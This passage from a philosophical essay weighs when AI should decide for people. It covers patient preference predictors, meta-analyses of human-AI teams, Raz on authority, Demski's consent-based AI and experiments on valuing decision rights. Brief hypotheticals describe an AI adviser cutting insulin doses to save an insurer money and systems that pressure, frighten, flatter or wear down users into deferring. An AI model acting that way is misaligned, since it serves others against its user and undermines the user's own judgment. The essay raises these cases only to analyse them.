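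Researchers can't ask unconscious patients what they want, so they describe hypothetical emergencies to people who can still decide and separately ask their relatives to guess the answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 19,526 paired answers. Over 90% of the scenarios concerned treatment the patient would need to stay alive. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* cites evidence that surrogates are wrong about a third of the time. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a more recent review, found a median agreement of 71%, with results ranging from 33% to 100%.

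Even these scores can overstate surrogates' accuracy. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* tested 200 pairs of patients and surrogates on stroke scenarios. In one scenario, surrogates correctly predicted 96% of patients' answers about a clot-dissolving drug. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who always guessed "yes" would have been right 97.5% of the time. Researchers correct for this with a statistic called kappa, which was 0.18 here, on a scale where 0 means people agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 means they agree perfectly.

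The evidence is mixed on whether more discussion within families helps surrogates. One small study from 1994 linked earlier discussion to much better guesses, but *I Wish I Knew* reports that such conversations may not make surrogates significantly more accurate. They mainly make surrogates less likely to say that they don't know.

In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a "patient preference predictor", which would use population surveys to infer a patient's wishes from facts such as age and sex. Critics replied that what most similar people want is the wrong basis for deciding a patient's treatment. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues tried to meet this criticism with a predictor they call the P4. They would further train a language model on a patient's own emails, medical records,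 questionnaire answers and past treatment decisions. It would predict which treatment the patient would want, how strongly, and how much she would want her family involved.

Their example is S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state whose husband and parents disagree about whether she would want to be kept alive. A survey might show that most women like her would refuse tube feeding, while her own writing might show that she would want it.

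*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), by Starke and colleagues, presented the first machine-learning predictor of this general kind. The team used survey data from 1,811 Swiss participants to predict whether each would want to be resuscitated if their heart stopped. Their models were right up to 70.6% of the time, more often than the participants' partners. That is only about as accurate as surrogates have been in many other studies, and the models predicted the answer to just one yes-or-no question.

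When Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues answered their critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), nobody had yet completed and formally tested a full P4. They cite a study in which a language model given interviews with people predicted their attitudes nearly as consistently as those people repeated their own answers two weeks later. The kidney study is less encouraging. Showing language models 20 of a person's earlier choices hardly improved their predictions of the next ones. Simple statistical models fitted to the same 20 choices reached about 82% accuracy in one version of the task, so the choices contained useful information that the language models failed to use. A P4 might do better because it would be trained on the patient's data, not just shown examples.

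Some critics would object even to a perfectly accurate P4. Stephen John argues that decisions for patients who once had autonomy should rest only on reasons those patients would have considered. If people who use certain words in emails tend to refuse ventilators, a P4 could use that pattern to predict a patient's refusal correctly, even though the pattern would have meant nothing to her. Jakob Mainz points out that patients may also care how others find out what they want. For example, a woman who would want her sister to decide does not get her wish if an algorithm decides instead, even if it picks the treatment her sister would have picked.

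Earp and colleagues answer the second point by having the P4 predict such wishes as well. The first is harder to answer, but it also applies to surrogates, who may guess by asking what they themselves would want. When a patient can't speak, refusing to use the P4 leaves her still unable to choose, and with a worse prediction or none.

Experienced surrogates seem to want help predicting what patients would choose, but still want to make the decision themselves. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 surrogates, of whom 21 supported using predictors but thought that surrogates should determine how treatment decisions are made. Some feared that hospitals would use a predictor to deny expensive care. The other five said they would not use one because they had decided according to the patient's best interests instead of trying to guess what the patient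 would have wanted.

None of this supports replacing Mara's choice, because she can say what she wants herself. A P4 is an alternative to a relative's guess, but System B would replace Mara's own answer. All of these studies use the patient's own answer as the standard of accuracy, so any disagreement between a P4 and the patient about what the patient wants counts as the P4's error. A welfarist who wants System B to overrule Mara therefore needs evidence that it can judge what is good for her better than she can, and not only that it can predict what she would choose.

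Predictors can also give patients more choice. Earp and colleagues welcome a suggestion that a P4 could draft an advance directive, which records a person's wishes in case she later loses the capacity to decide. She could then correct the draft while she still had that capacity.

### Whether a person and an AI do better together

Experiments give only limited support to having a person and an AI decide together, a compromise that people reluctant to let AI decide often suggest. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average the pairs did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. In one experiment described in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% of the time with the AI's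 help. They would have done better by always following the AI, which was right 73% of the time.

Results varied widely around the average. According to the summary in *Confirmation bias* (2025), pairs lost accuracy when they made decisions but gained when they created content. Where people were better than the AI, the pair usually did better than either alone. Studies from 2022 and 2023, taken by themselves, showed no overall effect in either direction, so a reader could have hoped that the problem was disappearing.

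In October 2026, human-AI pairs still did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents search for new experiments on generative AI, read them and extract the results. The agents found 420 papers, nearly all of them absent from the earlier review. Pairs beat people alone by 0.53 in Hedges' *g*, which is the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. In the comparisons that also tested the AI alone, pairs fell short of the better performer by 0.35.

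These experiments seriously weaken the assumption that adding human approval makes an AI's decisions safer, because people seem to have rejected too many good answers. Human oversight may also work poorly in driving. IIHS notes that people who supervise partly automated cars tend to lose attention and trust the technology too much.

However, only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone, and those experiments may be unusual. The benchmark is also demanding because the better performer is chosen after both scores are known, whereas a hospital has to guess in advance which will do better. The experiments vary widely, and the reviewers checked only small samples of their AI agents' work. Average performance is also a poor guide to rare disasters, where a human veto matters most.

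Some evidence suggests how people and AI could make better joint decisions. In the 2026 analysis, pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the earlier experiments and found that pairs tended to do better when people learned how their decisions had turned out. Explanations from the AI were associated with better joint performance when people got this feedback, and with worse performance when they did not. People may need practice to learn when an AI is wrong, and most experiments gave them little. These are correlations across different experiments, so they are more useful for choosing what to test next than for deciding what to do now.

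If an AI is better at part of a task, it makes sense to give it that part. A doctor could let an AI read the scan and spend her time finding out what the patient is afraid of. The AI would then make some choices the doctor used to make, but it doesn't follow that it should make the final decision about treatment.

### Who decides what counts as better

Someone has to choose a measure before we can say that an AI decides better. In the experiments the researchers chose it, and in driving it hardly matters who does. It matters most in Mara's case, because the measure could determine her treatment. System B should give her the treatment that lengthens her life if the hospital measures success in years of life, but the other treatment may be better if it measures satisfaction a year later. Better forecasts from System B would not settle which measure to use.

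Conly would reply that the measure should come from Mara's own goals, and that paternalism should only help her reach them. This works for the man with the antifreeze, who has no goal that the drink would serve. It works less well for a smoker who wants to be healthy and also enjoys smoking. To conclude that he is making a mistake, someone has to decide how much his pleasure counts against his health, and he may weigh them differently. Mara wants both time and work, so a system that ranked them for her could use only her own goals and still give her a life based on someone else's priorities.

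A welfarist can accept this and let people choose the measure while AI does the rest. This position is much weaker than the claim that AI should decide wherever it decides better, but it still leaves AI many decisions. Most people do not have strong views about how a car should merge into traffic or which of two equivalent antibiotics to take. They do have views about whether they want to arrive quickly or have a smooth ride, and they often discover those views only by making choices and seeing how they feel about the results.

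The gains from each decision can't simply be added up, because letting an AI decide may leave someone less able to judge the next case or to say what she wants from it. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show how working with AI affects learning or skill retention. A welfarist has good reason to count such losses, since they make people's lives worse. But comparisons of crash rates or test scores leave them out, so an AI could perform better in every comparison of single decisions and still leave people worse off after ten years of those decisions.

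## The view that handing over a choice can be an act of agency

People can also choose to let an AI decide for them. If Mara asks System B to arrange her treatment, she chooses how the treatment will be decided, even though she doesn't pick it herself. On this view, an AI can make a person's choices and widen them at the same time, because System B's offer to decide is another option that Mara can take or refuse. Scanlon is still in charge of his evening when he asks a friend to order his dinner, and Mara may still be in charge of her life when she hands over a more serious choice.

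The political philosopher Robert Paul Wolff thought that people give up their autonomy when they do something just because an authority told them to, even if they agreed beforehand to obey. He thought people should take advice only if they see the reasons for it. Raz replied that knowing when to follow someone else is one way of using one's autonomy wisely. *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism* (Gur, 2024) compares the two positions to examine the tension between authority and autonomy.

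### Raz's account of authority

Raz, in *The Problem of Authority* (2006), asks what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another." He calls his answer the service conception, because an authority is legitimate only if it serves the people it directs. It has four main parts:

- The dependence thesis: an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs.
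- The normal justification thesis: the usual way to justify an authority is to show that people act better on those reasons by following its directives than by relying on their own judgment.
- The pre-emption thesis: a directive replaces people's own weighing of those reasons, so they should not add it to the scales as one more reason.
- The independence condition: all this applies only to matters where getting it right is more important than deciding for oneself.

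In Raz's example, two people ask an arbitrator to settle a dispute. She should base her decision on the considerations that already bear on the dispute. If each of them goes back to their own view of those considerations after she rules, there was no point in asking her.

Suppose a man with diabetes has an AI adviser that recommends an insulin dose each evening based on his blood sugar and meals. He gets better results by following it than by guessing, and he probably doesn't value working out the dose for its own sake. On Raz's account, he should inject the recommended dose without redoing the calculation. The AI would violate the dependence thesis if it also lowered the dose to save his insurer money. Advice from it about whom to marry could fail the independence condition even if the advice were excellent.

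### Following an adviser without rechecking

Lange's *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) describes the "track-record" argument for pre-emption, which we can illustrate with numbers. Suppose a choice has two options, an AI picks the right one 90 times in 100, its user does so 70 times in 100, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree in 34 cases, and the AI is right in 27 of those. If the user always follows the AI, she gets 90 right. If she tosses a coin whenever they disagree, she gets 80. She does better by overruling the AI only if she can identify cases where she is more likely than the AI to be right.

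Raz thought people could sometimes recognize an authority's clear mistakes without repeating its work, because a clear mistake is not the same as a big one. If you add up thirty numbers and only one has a fraction, a total without a fraction is clearly wrong, though it may be only slightly out. A total that is out by thousands might look fine until you add everything up again. The man with diabetes can reject a dose ten times larger than yesterday's, but he is unlikely to notice one that is a fifth too large, which could still harm him.

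Lange, who writes about what to believe rather than what to do, thinks it is riskier to replace one's own reasons with an AI's judgment than with a human expert's. AI systems give fewer signs, such as hesitation, that they may be wrong, and users may assume that the AI has already considered everything they know. A doctor who drops her own reasoning for an unexplained diagnosis may end up with no reasons at all. This example fits a system that returns only a diagnosis better than a chatbot that explains itself, although a fluent explanation can also hide a mistake.

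Lange thinks users should treat the AI's output as one reason among others. They should defer to it unless the question is outside the area where the AI has proved reliable, there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user knows something the AI plausibly did not consider. In practice this is close to pre-emption with exceptions, because a user simply defers when none of these exceptions applies. Travis Quigley takes a similar view of obeying the state. He argues that an automatic habit of obeying, which people can break when something seems wrong, is likely to lead to better outcomes than deference that excludes their other reasons.

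### Why good advice is not permission

Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, examines Raz's claim that people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate. If Mara followed an excellent AI because she liked its voice, she would do the right things by luck. Raz thought that following an authority preserves a person's self-reliance, because she uses her own judgment to decide whom to follow. This is true of Mara only if she has good grounds for trusting System B, and she should check those grounds more carefully for a cancer treatment than for a cough medicine. Kirby argues that Raz is inconsistent about whether people must actually believe that an authority is legitimate, since his account of government seems to work only if they don't have to.

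On Raz's account, as Kirby explains, consent can justify an authority only in marginal cases, where the authority almost meets the other conditions anyway. So if System B advised Mara badly, her asking it to decide would not make it an authority for her. More worryingly, it might be an authority for her even if she never asked, provided it advised well on a matter where deciding for herself was not especially important.

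In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, Darwall objects that the fact that people would do better by obeying someone is the wrong kind of reason for that person to have authority over them. Estlund makes a similar point about the expert/boss fallacy, but Darwall also thinks that genuine authority makes people accountable for obeying. If Darwall is right, defenders of delegation should use Raz's conditions only to work out when it is wise to follow an AI, and the AI's permission to act has to come from the person who delegates.

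### Wanting to be guided

Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin based autonomy on whether people endorse their own motives. Frankfurt pointed out in 1971 that people have desires about their desires. An addict who hates being moved by his desire for a drug acts on a desire he rejects when he takes the drug, while an addict who is glad to want it acts on a desire he has made his own. By this standard, a woman who follows her AI's advice on spending acts on her own motives if she is glad to be someone who follows it, but not if she resents the advice and feels unable to ignore it.

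Dworkin applied the idea to obedience, arguing that a person who wants to live under the discipline of a monastery or an army is not less autonomous for that reason alone. But he also required that the person come to approve of such a life independently, without manipulation or deception. Frankfurt thought it did not matter how a person had come to identify with a desire. If an assistant spent years encouraging its user to be content with deferring to it, her contentment would meet Frankfurt's condition but not Dworkin's.

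Dworkin's requirement is difficult to apply because parents, teachers and advertisers influence everyone's approval of their own motives. Applying it means distinguishing influence that helps people judge from influence that bypasses their judgment. An AI that taught its user how to check its advice would be helping her judge, but one that told her, each time she decided for herself, how much longer she had taken might only be wearing her down.

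### Binding oneself in advance

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the sirens without wrecking his ship. He tells his sailors to plug their ears with wax, tie him to the mast and ignore him if he begs them to let him go. When they ignore him, they carry out his own earlier decision, even though he wants something else at that moment. A gambler could similarly tell an AI to block betting sites and keep them blocked, however well he later argues for unblocking them.

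A person who binds himself may later learn something that gives him good reason to change his mind. Ulysses knew in advance what would distort his judgment, and he bound himself only until the ship had passed the Sirens. The gambler's block has no such natural end. He might take a job testing betting software, or recover and want to trust himself again. The AI could wait 48 hours after he asks before lifting the block, since a passing urge would usually fade by then and a real change of mind would last.

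### Choices that cannot be taken back

Mill considered the most extreme case of self-binding, a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery, and thought the law should not enforce it. We normally leave people's voluntary choices alone out of respect for their liberty, but this person gives up all future use of his liberty, so respecting it is no longer a reason to leave his choice alone. Mill wrote that the principle of freedom cannot require that someone "should be free not to be free." Likewise, if Mara signed a contract that gave System B all her decisions for life with no way out, she could not defend it as an exercise of her agency, because the contract would end that agency.

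However, people often make permanent choices, and Mill did not want to forbid them. He thought his argument applied well beyond slavery, but he denied that people may drop any personal commitment at will, because others build their lives around such commitments. The important difference is between losing one option and losing the power to decide. A patient who chooses an amputation cannot undo it, but she goes on running her life. Someone who irrevocably delegates their decisions could not reverse any of them personally, even if each one were small and reversible.

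Mara could face both problems at once. If System B chose an operation, taking the choice back would be useless once the surgeon had started. She therefore needs a chance to withdraw before any irreversible step.

### Demski's proposal for an AI that acts on consent

In 2019, Abram Demski, a researcher in AI alignment, sketched an AI that would do only what people had delegated to it. Most proposals for a helpful AI, including Russell's, have it estimate what people value and then pursue that. Demski's AI would instead need informed consent, which he roughly defined as when a person wants the AI to do something and understands the consequences.

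He illustrated the difference with a golem that hates every moment of its existence but believes it loves life. An AI that maximised its estimate of the golem's good might kill it, whereas one that respected its autonomy could talk with it about what it wants but would not try to persuade it that it wants to die.

Demski imagined a household robot that does nothing until it is confident that its buyer has read the instruction booklet. The buyer can then allow it to ask what commands mean and to warn about their likely results. It does not press for private details, even if knowing them would help it serve the buyer.

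The robot can infer some consent. If it knows you like cream in your coffee, it can add cream without asking. A robot that needed explicit permission for everything would have to ask before each movement of its arm. Demski suggested that the robot should be more certain of your consent when more is at stake. Your consent covers only the consequences you could expect. If you send the robot for bananas, you don't need to know how its walk will affect next year's weather, but it may not choose a route because that route will cause a hurricane and an economic collapse.

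Demski admitted that the robot would have to work out what people believe and want, which is a central difficulty for an AI that learns their values. Children cannot give informed consent, so a robot that insisted on it could not change a baby's nappy. Many actions also affect people other than the user. He suggested asking only the people an action affects, but an action that affected the whole future might then need everyone's consent. Another participant in the discussion compared the proposal to website cookie notices, which people accept without reading, and thought that building a robot that could tell real consent from this kind would already require solving AI safety.

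Another participant asked why an AI should impose autonomy on people who do not value it. Demski replied that requiring consent is useful in case an AI has learned people's values wrongly, and that people who understood the risks could later agree to drop the requirement. Someone else thought informed consent might be easier for an AI to learn than all of human values, because it is less complex. That is an advantage, but an AI that waits for consent will sometimes fail to do things that people would have welcomed.

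### Conditions for keeping agency

These arguments support four conditions under which a person keeps her agency when she delegates to an AI. She should understand what she is handing over and have good grounds for trusting the AI with it. She should hand over only a limited range of decisions. She should have a practical way to take them back before any irreversible step. The system that benefits from the delegation should not have produced her willingness to do it.

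Limits on delegation are hard to set because nobody can foresee every case. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a person who lets an AI secretary decline unsolicited media requests. Then a long-standing collaborator writes to her as a journalist. The original permission no longer holds, and she could not have prevented the problem by writing a longer instruction. Under a limited delegation, the AI therefore needs a way to recognise unusual cases and bring them back to the person.

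The fourth condition becomes more important as AI gains influence over its users. Kumar (2024), in *Consent across power differentials*, asks how anyone can respect the wishes of a subject they have a lot of control over. If System B can change what Mara wants, it can get her to consent to almost anything, so asking her first protects her very little. It would help if someone with nothing to gain from the delegation told her about it.

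### Mara's delegation

The original example left unclear whether Mara had asked System B to decide. If she had not, she delegated nothing, however accurate its forecast was, and even if it correctly predicted that she would have handed over the choice if asked. Inferred consent may be enough for putting cream in her coffee, but the choice between more life and more work is too important for that, and System B could easily ask her.

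Suppose instead that Mara is exhausted after a month of tests. System A, which comes from a different company, explains how System B makes its forecasts and how often they have been wrong. She then asks System B to choose between the two treatments, to come back to her if new results change the odds, and to tell her its choice three days before the first dose. This delegation meets all four conditions. It would fail the first if she had only ticked a box on an admission form. It would fail the fourth if System B had frightened her into handing over the choice and its maker charged a fee for making it.

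Mara keeps her agency in this version, but handing over the choice may still be a mistake. Raz's independence condition might apply, because her treatment will shape what she can do with the rest of her life. She also gives up the demonstrative value that Scanlon sees in choosing.

### When separate delegations add up

The four conditions apply to one delegation at a time, so every delegation can meet them even if the person could not take back all of them together. Suppose Mara recovers and, over the next ten years, hands System B twelve parts of her life, including her savings, her taxes, her diet and most of her letters. Each time she is well informed, sets limits, can withdraw and is under no pressure. Each part would take her four hours a week to do herself, and she has ten spare hours a week. She could take back any one or two of them, but taking back all twelve would require 48 hours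 a week.

Handing over all twelve parts also makes her less informed. When she first handed over her savings, she could judge System B's work because she had managed them herself. Ten years later she has forgotten how, and most of what she knows about System B's performance comes from its own reports. The twelve parts depend on one another, too. If System B plans her travel around her savings and her diet around her travel, she may not be able to take back one without understanding the others.

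Mill's argument about slavery does not cover this case, because Mara never gives up her liberty in a single act. A defender of delegation might accept the outcome and point out that past choices always limit later ones. A woman who emigrates and raises her children abroad may never be able to go home, yet few people would say she has lost her agency. But the emigrant still decides how to live in her new country, whereas Mara has lost much of her ability to decide.

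One remedy is a fifth condition requiring people to consider, before each new delegation, whether they could take it back along with everything they have already handed over. Mara could also take back a different part each month, which would take four hours a week and let her practise all twelve once a year. This would preserve her skills and her ability to judge System B's work, but it would not give her time to do everything herself.

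She may not need to do everything herself. She could take a choice away from System B and give it to her sister, an accountant or a rival AI, and someone who can change who chooses for her whenever she likes keeps a good deal of control. But that control depends on whether other people still have the skills to help her, or whether a rival system can take over the records and arrangements that System B has built up.

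It is also unclear who should enforce a limit on the total. System B would be acting paternalistically if it refused, for her own good, to take over a thirteenth area of her life. It could instead warn her that she was close to being unable to manage without it, and help her take something back if she wanted to. If she understood the warning and went ahead anyway, someone who values delegation as an act of agency would have to decide whether Mill's limit applies to a person who gives up her freedom gradually.

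## Do people value choosing, or only what it gets them?

Several arguments about choice depend on guesses about what people want. Nozick expected his readers to refuse the experience machine, Yudkowsky asked his readers which future they would prefer, and defenders of delegation assume that some people would rather not decide. Asking people whether they value choosing is not enough, because someone who says she likes choosing may only mean that she likes what it gets her. Economists have therefore run experiments in which people can earn more, on average, by giving up control.

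### Putting a price on the right to decide

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, paired participants and gave one of each pair, the "principal", the right to choose between two versions of a project and set an effort level. Effort was a number equal to the project's percentage chance of success, and more effort cost more. The principal could keep this right or pass it to her partner, the "agent", who tended to earn more from the version that paid the principal less.

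A principal may keep the right to decide only because she expects the agent to make little effort. To account for this, the experimenters had each principal name the lowest effort at which she would let the agent decide. If he had chosen at least that much effort, he ran the project. Otherwise, she did. At exactly that minimum, she should be indifferent between the gamble she would create by running the project and the one the agent would create.

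Later, the principals saw both gambles again as plain lotteries, with no mention of projects or agents, and showed what sure sum each was worth to them. If the right to decide had no value of its own, the two sums should have been equal. If it did, then:

value of her own gamble + value of deciding = value of the agent's gamble

On average, principals kept the decision until the agent's gamble was worth 16.7% more to them than their own, or about $117 for a principal who valued her own gamble at $100. Most principals put a positive value on deciding, and the result held across ten versions of the game. The value rose with the stakes, so it was not just a small fixed sum that people were willing to give up. It also rose as the interests of principal and agent became more aligned. If principals were only wary of agents who wanted something different, we would expect it to fall.

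The method depends on principals setting the minimum carefully. A principal who set it too high because the game confused her would look just like one who valued the right to decide.

### Betting on oneself

*The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014) used a simpler task, in which people chose whether to bet on themselves or a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. Participants separately estimated each person's chance of being right. If they had only wanted money, they would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time based on those estimates, but they did so 64.9% of the time. The average participant was willing to give up 8% to 15% of the expected earnings from the bets to keep control.

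In a 2012 draft, Owens and colleagues describe how they separated this preference from overconfidence. Participants looked at each question for 15 seconds and estimated the percentage chance that they, or their partner, would get it right. They learned only afterwards that they would choose whose answer would earn them $20, and they could see their own estimates as they chose. A participant who gave herself a 50% chance and her partner 55%, but still bet on herself, was not overrating her ability, at least by her own estimates.

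The quiz participants may not have reported those figures entirely honestly. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* found that people deliberately overstate their confidence in themselves when this lets them keep a bet on their own performance. If the quiz participants did this too, they valued control more than the experiment suggests.

The average also hides large differences between people. In the draft, 69 participants made choices that fitted a consistent trade-off between money and control. By the stricter of two counts, 18 gave up expected money to bet on themselves, 6 gave up expected money to avoid betting on themselves, and the other 45 did neither.

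Another possible explanation is that people know less about a stranger's abilities than about their own, and dislike betting on the unknown. In the draft, Owens and colleagues test this by telling some participants how well their partner had done on an earlier quiz, how confident the partner was, and how many previous participants had answered the question correctly. These participants bet on themselves only 0.4 percentage points more often than their estimates implied, compared with 4.4 points among those who knew only the question. Only 26 people took part in the version with extra information, too few to settle the question. The smaller gap seems to support this explanation, but the average premium calculated person by person went up, and Owens and colleagues trace the small gap to a few participants who repeatedly bet on their partners.

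It is also unclear whether the quiz measures a wish to choose, because participants made a choice whichever way they bet. The bet only determined whose answer the money depended on. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) tried to separate three possible motives in experiments in France and Japan: independence from others, power, and self-reliance. People in both countries valued control, but only self-reliance had a significant effect. A republican might have expected independence from others to matter more, although the participants' anonymous laboratory partners had very little power over them.

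If self-reliance is the main motive, people may be about as reluctant to rely on a machine as on another person. Some older evidence supports this. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* cites a 2016 study in which people were unwilling to use algorithms that forecast far better than they did, unless they could influence the forecast slightly. Their willingness to accept so little influence suggests that they wanted a part in the result more than full control of it.

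### When people would rather not choose

The best-known evidence against wanting more choice is a study published in 2000, in which Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper found that shoppers who stopped at a display of 24 jams were much less likely to buy one than shoppers who stopped at a display of six. Psychologists call this effect choice overload, and it has been hard to reproduce reliably. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd, 2010) combined 50 experiments with 5,036 participants and found an average effect of almost exactly zero. The results varied a lot, with more options helping in some experiments and hurting in others.

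In *Choice Overload* (2015), Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman analysed 99 results from 7,202 participants to explain why the effects of having many options vary. They found that large sets of options cause trouble when the options are complex, when the decision is difficult, when people are unsure what they want, and when they are trying to decide rather than just browsing. Someone looking for a flat in an unfamiliar city probably meets all four conditions.

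Even where choice overload occurs, it is a reason to offer people fewer options, which is different from deciding for them. The renter facing four hundred flats could ask an AI for the best five and still want to pick one herself. The overload experiments therefore don't contradict the ones on decision rights. They are stronger evidence against an AI that gives users too many options than for one that chooses for them.

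Research on painful decisions gives better evidence that people sometimes want someone else to decide. In *Tragic Choices* (2009), Simona Botti, Kristina Orfali and Sheena Iyengar studied parents whose newborns had been on life support. In the United States, the parents usually decided whether to withdraw treatment, while in France the doctors usually did. Parents who felt they had caused the decision had more negative feelings about it. But participants in the research both disliked making such decisions and resented giving up the option to make them. People may also hand over a decision to avoid blame for its effects. Owens and colleagues cite several experiments in which people used intermediaries to shift the blame for a harmful choice.

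According to self-determination theory, which Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed, everyone needs autonomy, competence and close relationships. In a 2015 study of people in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States, Beiwen Chen and colleagues found that those who had more autonomy reported greater well-being in all four countries, whether or not they said they wanted more of it. This counts against the idea that autonomy benefits only people from cultures that prize it. But in this research autonomy means acting willingly, so someone who is happy to follow her mother's decision can still be autonomous. Iyengar and Lepper found in 1999 that Asian American children were most motivated when they believed their mothers had chosen a task for them, whereas Anglo American children preferred to choose for themselves. These studies suggest that people everywhere do badly when others control them,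 and that cultures differ over whether having someone else choose counts as being controlled.

### What workers want from AI

The largest survey of how much people want to leave to AI at work is by Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*. Between January and May 2025, they surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks that people do on computers. Their Human Agency Scale has five levels:

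- **H1:** the AI does the task entirely by itself.
- **H2:** the AI needs a little human input to do its best work.
- **H3:** the person and the AI are equal partners, and do better together than either would alone.
- **H4:** the AI needs human input to complete the task.
- **H5:** the AI cannot work without continuous human involvement.

H3, an equal partnership between worker and AI, was the most common answer in 47 of the 104 occupations. Editors were the only group who mostly chose H5, which means the task needs continuous human involvement. Shao and colleagues also had 52 AI experts rate how much human involvement each task required. Workers asked for more involvement than the experts thought necessary in 47.5% of tasks, the same amount in 26.9%, and less in about a quarter.

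The survey question was how much collaboration would be "needed to complete this task effectively", so these figures don't necessarily show that workers want to keep their agency. A worker who thinks that AI makes mistakes should give a high answer even if she wants to be rid of the task. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026) uses nearly the same question, so workers' answers on the scale are ambiguous in the same way. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed suggest that workers may also be wrong about what is effective.

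On a more useful survey question, workers rated from 1 to 5 how much they would want an AI to do a task for them if it could do it completely. The average rating was above 3 for 46.1% of tasks and at least 4 for only about 7%. In 69% of the responses of 3 or more, workers said one reason was to free up time for more valuable work. Workers were somewhat less keen to hand over tasks they enjoyed, though the correlation was weak (−0.28, where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one). In arts, design and media, the average was above 3 for only 17.1% of tasks. One worker there welcomed help with tedious parts of the workflow but wanted "No content creation."

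These answers fit the view that people delegate some choices to spend more time on others. They also suggest that people often want to keep the work, not specifically the decisions. An illustrator who hands over her invoices may keep drawing mostly because she enjoys it.

Few workers raised agency without prompting. In recorded interviews about how they imagined using AI, 28% expressed fear or another negative feeling. Of those, 45% doubted the AI's accuracy or abilities, 23% mentioned losing their jobs, and 16.3% mentioned the absence of human qualities, a category that includes losing creative control or a say in decisions. That last group is under 5% of everyone surveyed. Most of the workers who worried about AI therefore had instrumental concerns, such as poor performance or losing their jobs.

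Smaller studies report similar results. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) describes workshops in which 54 knowledge workers from seven industries often expected AI to do menial work and people to review it. They also worried about losing skills and about dehumanization. The paper notes that such studies record what workers want AI to do, but not what happens once a system is in place and workers have to adapt to it. A worker who wants an equal partnership with AI may have no say in whether she gets one.

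### How autonomy ranks among other principles

People may want to keep control but care more about other things. Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* with 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia. Each participant imagined using AI for medical treatment, a bank loan or education, then chose eleven times between two systems. Each system came with four of eleven ethical principles, such as privacy, fairness or dignity.

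Freedom and autonomy came ninth, ahead of only sustainability and solidarity. In the basic statistical model, replacing solidarity with privacy in a system's description raised the odds that people would choose the system by about 25%, while replacing solidarity with freedom and autonomy raised them by about 5%. The largest group, 47% of participants, showed no clear preference for any principle except responsibility. Carroll and colleagues call this group "ethically disengaged" and suggest that its members may trust institutions to oversee AI for them. The other three groups gave freedom and autonomy some weight, but none weighted it most heavily.

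The ranking probably understates how much people care about autonomy. Privacy came first, and one reason to want privacy is to run one's own life without others watching. In the loan example, the bank would decide with or without AI, so the applicant had little autonomy to lose. People may also assume they could refuse an AI's advice, and save their concern for things they expect to go wrong. Still, a company that designed its products around these answers would spend its money on privacy first, and might not address autonomy.

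### What preferences can settle

People can want things that aren't good for them and fail to want things that are, so a preference for choosing or for deferring doesn't prove whether choosing is good in itself. Someone who thinks autonomy deserves respect whether or not anyone asks for it can accept all of these results. So could Mill, who would probably say that people who prefer not to choose have had too little practice at it.

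The results matter much more to a welfarist who goes by people's preferences, because wanting to decide is itself a preference. Owens and colleagues point out that people who lose money through overconfidence are clearly worse off, but that it is less clear that people who knowingly pay for control are. People who overrule AI may likewise be knowingly giving up some accuracy to keep control, and researchers who record only accuracy would count all of that loss as error.

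Valuing the choice itself could also change what System B should do. With the earlier figures for Mara (10 and 6 for the two treatments, minus 1 if she is asked), the threshold for acting without asking was 75%. Suppose making the decision is also worth *v* to her. Asking gives her 9 + *v*, and acting on a forecast that is right with probability *p* gives her 6 + 4*p* on average, so System B should ask whenever *p* is below (3 + *v*)/4. If deciding is worth 8% as much to her as her preferred treatment, *v* is 0.8 and System B should ask unless it is more than 95% sure. At 15%, it should ask even if it is certain.

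These percentages come from $20 bets on quiz questions and may not carry over to serious illness. People might value control over their treatment far more or, like some of the bereaved parents, find it a burden. If deciding would distress Mara so much that *v* was −1, System B should act as soon as it was more than 50% sure. In the quiz experiment, some people paid for control and others paid to avoid it, so a welfarist has to find out which kind of person Mara is before saying whether System B should ask her.

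## Does AI in use widen or narrow people's own choices?

People can want to keep a choice and still lose it. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude mostly explain, advise and draft, so their users still make the final decision. But users gain little from making a decision themselves if they base it on flattery or a false claim. Whether AI widens people's choices therefore depends on how it affects what they believe, what they value and what they can do for themselves.

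### What people ask Claude to decide

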